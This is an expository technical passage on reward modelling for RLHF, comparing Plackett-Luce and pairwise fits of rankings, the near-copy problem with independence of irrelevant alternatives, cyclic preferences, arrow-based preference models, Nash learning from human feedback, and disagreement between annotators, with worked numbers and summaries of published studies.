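An interface can also collect less than a full ranking. With nine answers, a full ranking gives the order of all 36 pairs, naming the best and worst gives the order of 15, and naming only the best gives the order of eight. The probability of a partial result is the sum of the probabilities of all full rankings consistent with it. For a best-only choice, this sum reduces to the first factor in the formula, so a vote for A has a loss of −log 0.67 = 0.41.

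*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies how many lists people must judge before a system can identify the best item. The theoretical minimum falls by a factor of m if people rank their top m items in each list instead of naming one favourite. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) attributes a saving of this size to the number of pairwise comparisons, because a top-m ranking yields on the order of m times as many as a single favourite does.

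Best-and-worst data, which the Qwen2 team used, need more care, because selecting pairs by their outcome can exaggerate the gaps between scores even when every label correctly records someone's ranking. Suppose annotators rank A, B and C by the Plackett-Luce model with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a developer keeps only the top and bottom answers from each ranking. A is paired with C only when the order is A, B, C or C, B, A, and the first order is 20 times as likely as the second. In a direct comparison, A would beat C by only 7.4 to 1. The fitted scores become 3.0, 1.2 and 0, and with λ at 1 the ideal trained model writes A 82% of the time instead of 67%.

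### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Rank breaking keeps all the pairs and fits them as if they were separate comparisons. For the order A, B, C, the pair probabilities are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88. Their product is 0.47, close to the 0.49 from Plackett-Luce. But three independent comparisons with these probabilities would form a cycle 13% of the time, and a ranking can't contain a cycle.

Pairs from one ranking also share mistakes. An annotator who misses A's best point may put A last, which makes two labels wrong. Plackett-Luce gives A a 5.3% chance of coming last, while multiplying the probabilities that A loses to each of the other two answers gives 3.2%.

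If Plackett-Luce holds, these dependencies don't pull the scores towards a wrong value, because each pair taken alone follows the Bradley-Terry model. They do mean that 36 pairs from one ranking contain less information than 36 separate comparisons. The difference is easy to calculate when all the answers are equally good and each has its own score. The table shows how many separately judged random pairs would estimate the scores as precisely as one list:

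| Answers in the list | Pairs in the list | Full ranking, Plackett-Luce fit | Full ranking, split into pairs | Best answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Asking for a ranking of nine answers instead of one comparison multiplies the information by about 11. Fitting the ranking with Plackett-Luce adds another 14%, compared with about 6% for a ranking of four answers. Nearly all of the benefit comes from collecting more judgements per prompt. Treating the 36 pairs in a nine-answer ranking as independent would make the reported margins of error too small by a factor of 1.8.

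### What the theorem guarantees

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two fits for reward models. They assume that an answer's true score is a weighted sum of known features of the text, and that annotators rank K answers by the Plackett-Luce model. Both fits are then consistent, meaning that the estimated weights approach the true ones as rankings accumulate. For a large number of rankings, n,

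√n × (Plackett-Luce estimate − truth) → normal with covariance I⁻¹,

√n × (split-pair estimate − truth) → normal with covariance V,

where I is the information in one ranking and V is at least as large as I⁻¹ in every direction. The Plackett-Luce fit is therefore more efficient, which is the usual advantage of fitting the true probability of the data. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, its error was smaller for lists of four, and the advantage was larger for lists of nine.

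For a finite number of rankings, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for the Plackett-Luce fit that grows with K², while the bound for split pairs has no such factor. They think the extra factor comes from a loose proof rather than a real weakness of the fit.

The guarantee also depends on the model being true. Fitting split pairs assumes only that each pair's order follows Bradley-Terry, whereas the Plackett-Luce fit assumes that the whole distribution of rankings follows that model. When the model is false, the two fits can give different scores, and the more efficient one may match people's preferences less closely.

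Convergence also does not guarantee a good choice of answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which always picking the one with the highest estimated score has an average loss of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons there are. Some answers appear too rarely in the data, so their scores can be too high by chance. To correct for this, Zhu and colleagues subtract an allowance for uncertainty before choosing.

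### InstructGPT and Starling

OpenAI's 2022 language model InstructGPT is the best-known example of rank breaking. Annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs. When they shuffled those pairs into the training data separately, the reward model overfitted because the same answer appeared in several pairs. They instead kept all the pairs from a ranking in the same batch and averaged their losses. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs and a ranking of four yields 6, so without averaging the longer ranking would count six times as much. Keeping the pairs together also saves computation, because the network scores each of the nine answers once instead of computing 72 scores for 36 separate pairs.

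A Berkeley team including Zhu and Jiao instead used the Plackett-Luce loss to train the reward model for Starling, a chat model it released in 2023, on GPT-4's rankings of seven answers. Starling also differed from InstructGPT in its data and starting model, so comparing the two can't show which loss is better.

### Adding a near-copy

Plackett-Luce assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, usually shortened to IIA. Formally, for any two answers A and B,

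P(A chosen from a set) / P(B chosen from the same set)

is the same for every set that contains both. This is Luce's 1959 axiom.

Suppose A and B are equally good, so each wins half the time. Now add B′, a copy of B with one word changed. People who preferred A should still prefer it, and the rest should divide between B and B′, so A's chance of coming first should stay at 1/2. But Plackett-Luce gives all three answers the same score, which lowers A's chance to 1/3.

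Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that human preferences between texts can't satisfy IIA, because nearly every text has others that mean the same thing. In their example of guessing someone's favourite pet, offering "feline" beside "cat" shouldn't make the person less likely to choose "dog".

Lists with copies also show that the Plackett-Luce model overstates how much can be learned from one ranking. Under the model, pairs with no answer in common are independent within a ranking, so a list with 50 copies of A and 50 of B would provide 50 independent comparisons from one annotator. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) use this independence to prove that ranking K answers can cut the number of queries by a factor of about K. They doubt that the saving is real, since no one would judge the same two texts afresh 50 times within a single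 ranking.

### Yellott's theorem

In 1977 the psychologist John Yellott studied random utility models whose disturbances are independent and have the same distribution for every option. He proved that with three or more options, IIA holds for all possible scores only if that distribution is Gumbel. Pairwise comparisons alone can't show that the distribution is Gumbel, because they reveal only the distribution of the difference between two disturbances, and other distributions can also make that difference logistic.

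The near-copy problem comes from assuming that the disturbances are independent, since an annotator who happens to like B today should also like B′ today. Replacing the Gumbel distribution with a Gaussian one therefore doesn't solve it. Independent Gaussian disturbances do violate IIA, but A, B and B′ still have equal scores and interchangeable disturbances, so each comes first a third of the time.

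### Models that recognize similar answers

One solution is to correlate the disturbances. If they are Gaussian with equal variances, and those of B and B′ have correlation ρ,

P(A first) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / 2π.

This gives 0.33 when ρ is 0, 0.45 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.50 when ρ is 1. However, nine answers have 36 correlations, and computing the chance that a given answer comes first means integrating over eight dimensions. A reward model would also have to predict the correlations for texts outside its training data, perhaps from how similar the texts are.

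Nested choice models are easier to compute. The modeller sorts the answers into groups, and the annotator chooses a group and then an answer within it:

P(group) is proportional to [sum of exp(r/μ) over the group]^μ,

where μ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that members of a group are closer substitutes. With A in one group and B and B′ in another, A comes first with probability 1/(1 + 2^μ). That is 0.33 at μ = 1, 0.41 at μ = 0.5 and nearly 0.50 when μ is close to 0. But someone has to define the groups, and one answer may resemble another in content and a third in tone.

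A mixture model assumes several types of annotator, each with its own scores, and averages their choice probabilities. Suppose half the annotators score A five points above B and B′, and the other half score it five points below. A's chance of coming first among the three is 49.5%, though each type obeys IIA. Fitting a mixture requires enough data to separate the types, and rankings are more useful for this than single pairs. A mixture also gives each answer several scores, so a developer who wants one reward has to decide how to combine them.

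### How vote splitting misleads a reward model

Xu and colleagues argue that assuming independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can worsen a language model as well as make forecasts inaccurate. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and each chooses a favourite from A, a near-copy A′, and B. The votes split 30%, 30% and 40%. A Plackett-Luce model fitted to these shares scores B above A by log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. If the same people compared only A with B, the fit would score A above B by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

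They prove a general version for two kinds of answer, where annotators care only about the kind. Let z be the share of the popular kind among the answers the starting model writes, and K the number of answers offered. With unlimited data, training drives out the popular kind if its share of supporters is below

(z − z^K) / (1 − z^K − (1 − z)^K).

When K is 2, the threshold is 50% for any z, so the majority wins. If the starting model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, the threshold is 60% for three answers, 66% for four and 78% for ten. The failure is therefore more likely when the starting model already writes mostly what people want, because the good answers split the votes.

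To test this with a neural network, Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also served as the annotator, selecting for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether the options were one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Reward models trained on 800 pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. Those trained on 800 lists of four did worse than guessing and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

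The failure also occurred in a real reward model, though the experiment used an artificial annotator and built in a three-to-one imbalance. Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts.

Their argument concerns favourites, and it doesn't carry over to full rankings that developers split into pairs. Return to A, B and B′, and suppose half the annotators rank A above both copies and half rank it below both. The same preferences then give three different results:

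| Data and fit | Score of A relative to B and B′ |
|---|---|
| Best answer only | +0.69 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | −0.25 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 0 |

Only splitting the rankings into pairs gives the right result, because each annotator orders A and B the same way with or without B′. InstructGPT's method, which uses these pairs, is therefore more robust to near-copies than Plackett-Luce when the Plackett-Luce model is false, though it is less efficient when the model is true.

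### When the data are only pairs

Xu and colleagues' objection mostly doesn't apply to ordinary reward modelling. Each comparison in a dataset of pairs has only two answers, so there is no third to split the vote, and they accept that the usual method and DPO fail in this way only with longer lists. The number of ways to phrase an idea doesn't distort reinforcement learning either. If the starting model splits an idea's probability evenly among 100 phrasings, the penalty for departing from that model preserves the split.

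Some less common methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning uses the language model's own log probability as the score, and aims for the model to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has 10 equivalent phrasings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. The method would make each phrasing of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the other, so the popular idea would get 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the total probability instead of 60%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, which have more possible phrasings, but they didn't test this on a real language model.

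Even with pair data, the final ranking can depend on which other answers are included. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which RLHF chose the majority's favourite of two options almost every time. Adding a third option made it choose the less popular of the original two almost every time. This switch is another effect of the Bradley-Terry fit's reliance on average win rates. The paper calls it a violation of IIA too, but applies the term to which option the trained model ends up writing, while Xu and colleagues apply it to the odds of a person's choice.

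### Did lists help in practice?

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built rankings from pairwise comparisons. In their method, LiRE, an annotator compares two clips of simulated robots at a time and may call a tie. Each new clip is placed in the ranked list by binary search: it is compared with the middle clip, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ranking 100 clips takes at most 573 comparisons and yields 4,950 pairs. Judging 573 separate pairs instead would cover up to 1,146 clips but yield only 573 pairs.

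LiRE deduces the extra pairs by assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. These pairs help the reward model give clips that are far apart in the list a larger difference in score. They can also multiply an error, because a good clip that the annotator misjudges in the first step of the search lands in the wrong half of the list and may lose dozens of pairs it should have won.

Choi and colleagues report that LiRE beat existing methods on most tasks, often by a wide margin, with the same number of labels. In these main comparisons, a program generated the labels from each task's true reward; a separate experiment used human feedback. The lists may not explain the whole gain, because LiRE also used a different formula for turning scores into probabilities. LiRE's main version uses a pairwise loss, so the gain doesn't come from a ranking model. A Plackett-Luce loss on the same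 lists did worse in most cases.

The cleanest comparison of the two losses comes from Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. The researchers trained one reward model with Plackett-Luce and another on the split pairs, using the same number and kind of ranking queries. Each method had five runs per setting, and these are the average success rates of the trained robots:

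| Task | Pictures ranked | Plackett-Luce | Split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 / 4 / 5 | 74% / 86% / 81% | 83% / 84% / 89% |
| Close a door | 3 / 4 / 5 | 40% / 48% / 54% | 44% / 52% / 47% |
| Press a button | 3 / 4 / 5 | 22% / 41% / 26% | 36% / 45% / 7% |

Splitting rankings into pairs did better than Plackett-Luce in six of the nine comparisons. Plackett-Luce appeared significantly better only on the button task with five pictures (p = 0.045), but correcting for multiple tests raised p to 0.405. Katkuri and colleagues take that result as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help, but with five runs and nine comparisons, chance explains it just as well.

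More pairs per query didn't clearly help either. A baseline that asked for four single comparisons per round succeeded 89%, 39% and 38% of the time on the three tasks. Its 55% average was slightly higher than that of either ranking method, both of which asked for four rankings per round. In a smaller test on the drawer task, one ranking of three pictures per round gave success rates of 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with split pairs, though single runs ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers drew the pictures at random, so many lists may have contained near-identical scenes whose order carried little information.

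Both experiments trained robots, and neither compared the losses on language-model answers. Katkuri and colleagues also cite Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can reduce the amount of data needed, but found that splitting the same rankings into pairs was faster to compute and performed better than Plackett-Luce.

For human annotators, the length of the list may matter more than the loss. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to offer people at most seven options, because people struggle to keep more in mind. The calculation that a ranking of nine answers is worth 11 or 12 comparisons assumes that the annotator judges the fifth and sixth answers as carefully as a pair shown alone.

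## Preferences that form cycles

Neither a ranking nor a set of scores can contain a cycle. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so any model that compares single scores predicts that A beats C. Psychologists call such preferences transitive. Real choices can violate transitivity when one person attends to different features in different comparisons, or when a group's preferences form a cycle even though every member has a consistent ranking.

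### One person who weighs different features

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to choose between gambles. One gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, so some people ignored the chances and took the bigger prize. When the same people compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances was too large to overlook, and they chose the one with the better chance. They preferred each gamble to the next one down the list, but the last to the first. Tversky had selected participants who showed signs of this habit in an earlier test, so his experiment shows that individual cycles can happen but not how common they are.

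Psychologists still disagree about whether a person's preferences can really form cycles. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that much of the evidence has a simpler explanation. Someone can hold a consistent ranking at every moment but change it between sessions, and the options they choose most often in each pair may then form a cycle. In their own data on repeated choices between gambles, they found little sign of true intransitivity.

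Answers to a prompt also differ on several features at once, and a sensible-looking rule can produce a cycle. Suppose an annotator rates three answers and prefers whichever does better on more of the criteria:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone. If the annotator added up the ratings instead, each answer would total 6 and there would be no cycle.

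### Consistent people, cyclic majority

Now suppose there are three groups of equal size. One ranks the answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Nobody's ranking contains a cycle, but the majority preferences form one: two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each answer wins one contest and loses the other, both by 2 to 1. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century.

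The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this cycle. Every answer has an average win rate of 50%, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although one answer in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. The average loss is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.637 for a model that used the real probabilities, and more data won't reduce the difference. People aren't evenly split on any pair, even though equal scores would normally suggest that they are.

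### How common are cycles in preference data?

Counting cycles in the labels doesn't answer this, because chance produces them too. If annotators flipped a coin for each of the three pairs, their labels would form a cycle 25% of the time. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, where the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the rate was 13%. In the three-group population, with a different random person judging each pair, the rate would be 33%, so even a strong cycle raises it only eight percentage points above coin flipping.

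Confirming that a 2-to-1 majority on one pair isn't due to chance takes about 35 labels. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, and many never compare the third pair needed to show a cycle among three items.

A table in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough check on whether a model's preference labels form cycles. The researchers used various methods to train a language model to summarize text, and had PaLM 2, a larger language model, compare the results. The table gives win rates between all 14 versions. Of the 364 possible groups of three versions, only two form cycles, and every win rate in those two lies between 50.1% and 51.2%. It would take 10,000 comparisons to put a win rate of 51% two standard errors from an even split, so both cycles could easily be chance. However, the win rates are averages over many prompts, so cycles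 on individual prompts could cancel out.

### Reading both answers together

The most direct way to allow cycles is to replace separate scores for each answer with a pair preference model, which reads the prompt and both answers as one text and returns the probability that the first answer is better. Munos and colleagues, for instance, instruct a language model to act as an expert rater of summaries and output 1 or 2. With enough data, such a model can learn that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time.

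A pair model also avoids a problem with average win rates. In the earlier example, where B outranks A only because of B's record against C, a pair model can learn directly that A beats B 51% of the time, whatever else is in the dataset. Munos and colleagues therefore expect pair models to need less retraining when the language model starts producing different answers. They add that, with limited data, a pair model will still be more accurate on the kinds of pairs it has seen most often.

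A pair model's prediction depends on which answer comes first, because a language model doesn't process the start and end of a text symmetrically. This is one of two drawbacks that *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. For example, the model might give A a 70% chance of being preferred when A comes first and 54% when it comes second. Developers shuffle the order during training, but the paper reports that the predictions remain highly asymmetric. Averaging the two orders (62% here) removes the inconsistency but takes twice the computation.

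The other drawback of a pair model is the number of comparisons it needs. A reward model scores 64 answers in 64 runs, but a pair model needs 2,016 runs to compare every pair, or 4,032 to compare them in both orders. This matters most for best-of-n selection, where n may be large.

### An arrow for each answer

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, the General Preference Model, reads each answer once, as a reward model does, but returns a list of numbers instead of one. In the smallest version there are two numbers, x and y, which we can draw as an arrow from the centre of a circle. The model compares two arrows with this formula:

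s(A over B) = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B), and P(A over B) = σ(s(A over B)).

Swapping A and B changes only the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 1 and the order of the answers makes no difference. If both arrows have length 1, s is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. An answer therefore beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own.

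Now place three arrows 120 degrees apart, with A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). B is a third of a turn anticlockwise from A, C is a third of a turn from B, and A is a third of a turn from C. The sine of 120 degrees is 0.87, so

P(A over B) = P(B over C) = P(C over A) = σ(0.87) = 0.70.

Multiplying s by 0.80 would reproduce the 67% in the three-group example. Zhang and colleagues instead multiply s by 10 in their experiments, which would make each win in this cycle almost certain. Prompt-dependent weights also scale the result up or down.

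The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every answer's arrow is (r, 1), where r is the answer's score. The formula for s then reduces to r(A) − r(B), and all the arrows point into the same half of the circle, so no cycle can form. Longer lists of numbers work like several circles whose values of s are added together. Zhang and colleagues prove that a long enough list can reproduce any table of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. In practice they use two to eight numbers per answer, so the model can represent some patterns exactly and only approximate others.

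### An answer that beats the whole cycle

Suppose A, B and C form a cycle because they differ in style, while a fourth answer, D, is better than all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that placing all four answers on a single circle cannot represent these preferences.

D beats A, B and C only if all three of their arrows lie within the half-turn anticlockwise from its own. But if all three fit within half a turn, the one furthest clockwise beats the other two, so they don't form a cycle. When the three arrows are 120 degrees apart, half a turn never contains more than two of them. If D points to 330 degrees, for example, s is 0.5 against A, 0.5 against B and −1 against C. Turning D's arrow only changes which opponent it loses to, and lengthening it makes the wins and losses larger without turning any loss into a win.

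Adding a second circle solves this case. In the first circle, A, B and C form their cycle, and D has an arrow of length zero. In the second, A, B and C all point the same way and D points a quarter-turn clockwise from them, so D beats all three.

Huang and colleagues also claim that for any fixed number of circles, there is some cycle that the model can't represent together with a dominant answer. Their proof doesn't quite show this, because it puts the same cycle in every circle when one circle would have been enough. The claim does hold for other cycles if the model has to reproduce the exact odds. Suppose five answers each beat the next by the same margin and tie with the other two. Reproducing these odds takes both circles of a four-number model, and D's five values of s must then add up to zero, so D can't beat all five answers.

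The solution Huang and colleagues propose, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds an ordinary score to the arrows:

s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + the arrow term.

With one circle and arrows of length 1, the arrow term lies between −1 and 1. If D has a score of 2 and the others have 0, D's total is at least 1 against each of them, so it wins at least 73% of the time whatever cycle the others form. With one circle, the hybrid is equivalent to a four-number arrow model in which two of the numbers are the score and a constant, but the separate score makes a clear winner easier to learn.

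Huang and colleagues call the two parts transitive and cyclic, but these names can mislead. They prove that any table of log odds splits uniquely into a score for each answer, which is its average log odds against all the answers, and a remainder that averages to zero for each answer. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90% of the time, a log odds of 2.20. The scores are 1.46, 0 and −1.46, so they account for 1.46 of the log odds for A over B and for B over C, and 2.93 for A over C. The remainder is 0.73 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a perfect cycle even though nobody's preferences contain one. A useful cyclic part is therefore evidence that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fit, but not necessarily that preferences form cycles.

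### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles they built from UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to the same prompt that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty again. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples.

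The General Preference Model correctly predicted 100% of the preferences in each of the four datasets, while Bradley-Terry models predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A model that gives each response a single score can order at most two of the three pairs in a cycle correctly, so its ceiling is 67%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results come fairly close to that ceiling, although Zhang and colleagues compare the results to random guessing.

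The 100% result shows that the model can represent cycles. It is weak evidence that the model would recognize them in new data, because the test pairs came from the same small datasets as the training pairs. Every group of three in those datasets was also a cycle, so a model that had learned this could infer the third pair from the other two. The cycles came from switching the criterion between comparisons, and no annotator had expressed any of these preferences.

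Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with a fourth answer that beat the other three. Half of the six pairs include this dominant answer, so a model that recognizes it and guesses on the rest gets 75% right. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognize the dominant answer, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid reached about 75% sooner than a four-number arrow model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-number arrow model never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

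### Tests on ordinary benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The General Preference Model scored 82.29% and Bradley-Terry 74.85% when trained from Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 91.90% and 90.56%.

Huang and colleagues later trained all three kinds of model themselves, on a version of the same data, and got these average scores. Where they tried two sizes of a model, the table gives the better one:

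| Benchmark and starting model | Bradley-Terry | Arrow model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.99% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The seven-point gain on Gemma-2B shrank to about one point in the second study. Arrow models with two or four numbers scored between 80% and 81% in both studies, but the Bradley-Terry model scored nearly five points higher in the second than in the first. Most of the original gain therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

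The hybrid came first in every row, but its margins of 0.85 to 1.23 points are small enough for sampling error to matter. Huang and colleagues emphasize its results on questions with several equally good answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 74.51% on these and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53%, but there are only about a hundred such questions, so the difference is a single question. Some of the design choices also look doubtful. The highest Llama average on RewardBench 2, 71.25%, came from a version of the hybrid without the limit on arrow length that the theory requires.

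These benchmarks can't show whether modelling cycles helps, because their questions contain no cycles. The designers marked some answers as right and others as wrong, so a model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get every question right. If the hybrid really is better here, its extra numbers must help in some other way, perhaps by accounting for training labels that don't fit the logistic curve.

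### Tests on trained language models

Both teams also used their preference models to train a language model in rounds. In each round, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the winners more likely.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with its own. After three rounds with the 8-billion-parameter preference models and the team's own training method, the language model trained on arrows won 41.5% of comparisons and the one trained on Bradley-Terry scores won 38.6%. But the arrow-trained model's answers had grown to an average of 3,249 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 1,969. After a correction for length, the model trained on Bradley-Terry scores led by 40.4% to 39.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the arrow model may value thorough answers more, but it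 may simply have a stronger bias towards length.

Huang and colleagues got their best result by changing the weights of the hybrid's two parts between rounds. With the Gemma-2B preference models, the length-corrected win rate after three rounds was 44.8% with changing weights, 43.0% with constant weights and 40.1% with Bradley-Terry. They explain that the language model should learn general quality before the finer, cyclic preferences. Even so, their schedule used the arrow part sparingly, with a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the score's weight was always above 1.5. In tests with the Llama preference model, reversing the schedule to emphasize the arrow part early lowered the win rate from 41.9% to 38.7%, while constant weights and Bradley-Terry both gave 40.6%.

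### What "best" means without a score

A preference model without scores has no highest-scoring answer to train a language model toward. In the three-group cycle, a language model that always writes A loses 67% of the time to one that always writes C, and every other fixed choice also loses to another answer most of the time.

Munos and colleagues borrow a solution from game theory. They treat training as a game in which two language models each write an answer and the preferred answer wins. They look for

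the model that maximises: its lowest win rate against any other model.

If both players use this model, neither can do better by switching, a situation called a Nash equilibrium. Such a model always exists if it may choose its answers at random. No other model beats it more than half the time. In the three-group cycle, the solution is to write A, B and C a third of the time each. If one answer beats all the others, the solution is to always write it. Munos and colleagues also add the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and prove that the penalized game has exactly one solution.

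The Nash solution is less intuitive when the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. Without a penalty, the Nash solution produces A 33% of the time, B 50% and C 17%. Each answer's share is proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. A therefore appears twice as often as C, even though C's average win rate is 55% and A's is 40%.

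To approach the solution, Munos and colleagues train the language model against an opponent that mixes its current version with its starting version. The language model and the opponent each write an answer, and a pair preference model estimates the chance that the language model's answer is better. Training makes that answer more likely if the chance is above one half and less likely if it is below. In the experiment with summaries, opponents weighted towards the current version gave the best results. The strongest model beat one trained by ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues don't claim that this proves their method superior, because the two methods used different preference models and they hadn't fully tuned the settings.

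### Two arguments against maximising the score

Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution represents a divided population better, and that small changes in the population affect it less. Suppose 34% of people rank three answers A, B, C, another 34% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 32% rank them C, A, B. B has a slightly higher average win rate than A or C, so a model that only maximises the Bradley-Terry score always writes B. If 2% of people moved from the second group to the third, the model would always write A. In both cases, the Nash solution gives each answer a probability close to one third.

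The contrast is much smaller with the penalty that developers normally use. The fitted scores are only 0.03 apart, so if λ is 1 and the starting model writes each answer equally often, a model trained with ordinary RLHF would write B 34% of the time, A 33% and C 32%. Maximising the score gives an extreme result here only if the penalty is very weak.

Their other argument applies even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Let the scores be 2.20 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. If the language model can write anything, it should always write A, both to maximise its score and to win comparisons. But suppose some limitation forces it to write C twice as often as A. Writing C 67% of the time and A 33% gives an average score of 0.73, higher than the 0.69 from always writing B. Yet always writing B beats that mixture 50.5% of the time.

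The two goals differ because increasing a lead always raises the average score, but a win counts the same however large the lead. If A scored 20 and B scored 1.5, the mixture would have an average score of 6.7, but B would still beat it about 55% of the time. Real language models face such limits, since a change that improves one answer often makes others worse. Maximising the average score makes sense only if a large score gap means a strong preference, which comparisons alone can't establish.

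### Should a developer model the cycle?

An apparent cycle may be noise. A flexible preference model trained on one label per pair can learn accidental cycles as readily as real ones, whereas a model that gives each response a single score averages them away. This is a reason to look for repeated labels on all three pairs before choosing a model that allows cycles. If annotators cause the cycle by switching criteria between pairs, clearer instructions may work better than a more flexible model.

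Cycles among mediocre answers also do little harm. If D beats each of A, B and C 90% of the time, D has the highest average win rate and the Bradley-Terry model ranks it first, however it ranks the others. For best-of-n selection, a cycle matters only when it includes the best answers available.

Even then, choosing at random may not give readers better answers on average. In the three-group cycle, a model that always writes A gives one group its first choice, one its second and one its last. A model that writes each answer a third of the time gives every reader their first, second and last choices equally often. Over many prompts, this shares the last choices more fairly among the groups but doesn't make them less frequent overall. To give everyone their first choice, the developer would have to know which group each reader belongs to.

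## Disagreement between people

Before a developer can give each group the answers it wants, they have to find out whether distinct groups exist. Suppose annotators choose A over B 55% of the time. They may all share a standard by which A is barely better, but often make mistakes because the two answers are so close in quality. Or 55% of them may reliably prefer A while the other 45% reliably prefer B. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same score gap, 0.20, in both cases.

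Asking the same people twice separates the two explanations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that

lasting disagreement = 2 × (chance that two people disagree − chance that one person gives two different answers).

A 55 to 45 split can come from slips around a shared standard or from fixed tastes, and in both cases two different people disagree 49.5% of the time. If it comes from slips, one person's two answers to the same question also differ 49.5% of the time, and lasting disagreement is 0. If it comes from fixed tastes, each person gives the same answer both times, and lasting disagreement is 0.99. Single anonymous labels are consistent with both values and everything in between. They are also consistent with a population that mostly sees no difference and guesses. Saravanan and colleagues show that developers therefore need an option to abstain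 as well as repeated questions.

The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent draws from the same tastes. An annotator who remembers their first answer will repeat any mistake in it, and the mistake then looks like a taste. Someone who misreads the instructions the same way each time also adds to lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all lasting disagreement reflects values worth respecting.

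### A slight majority against a strong minority

Even when the disagreement is real, labels show how many people prefer each answer but not how strongly. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and let utility be how much a person values an answer. For 55% of people, A has a utility of 1 and B has a utility of 0. For the other 45%, A has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 10. A wins 55% of the labels, so the fitted logistic model scores it higher than B by log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20, even though A's mean utility is 0.55 and B's is 4.5.

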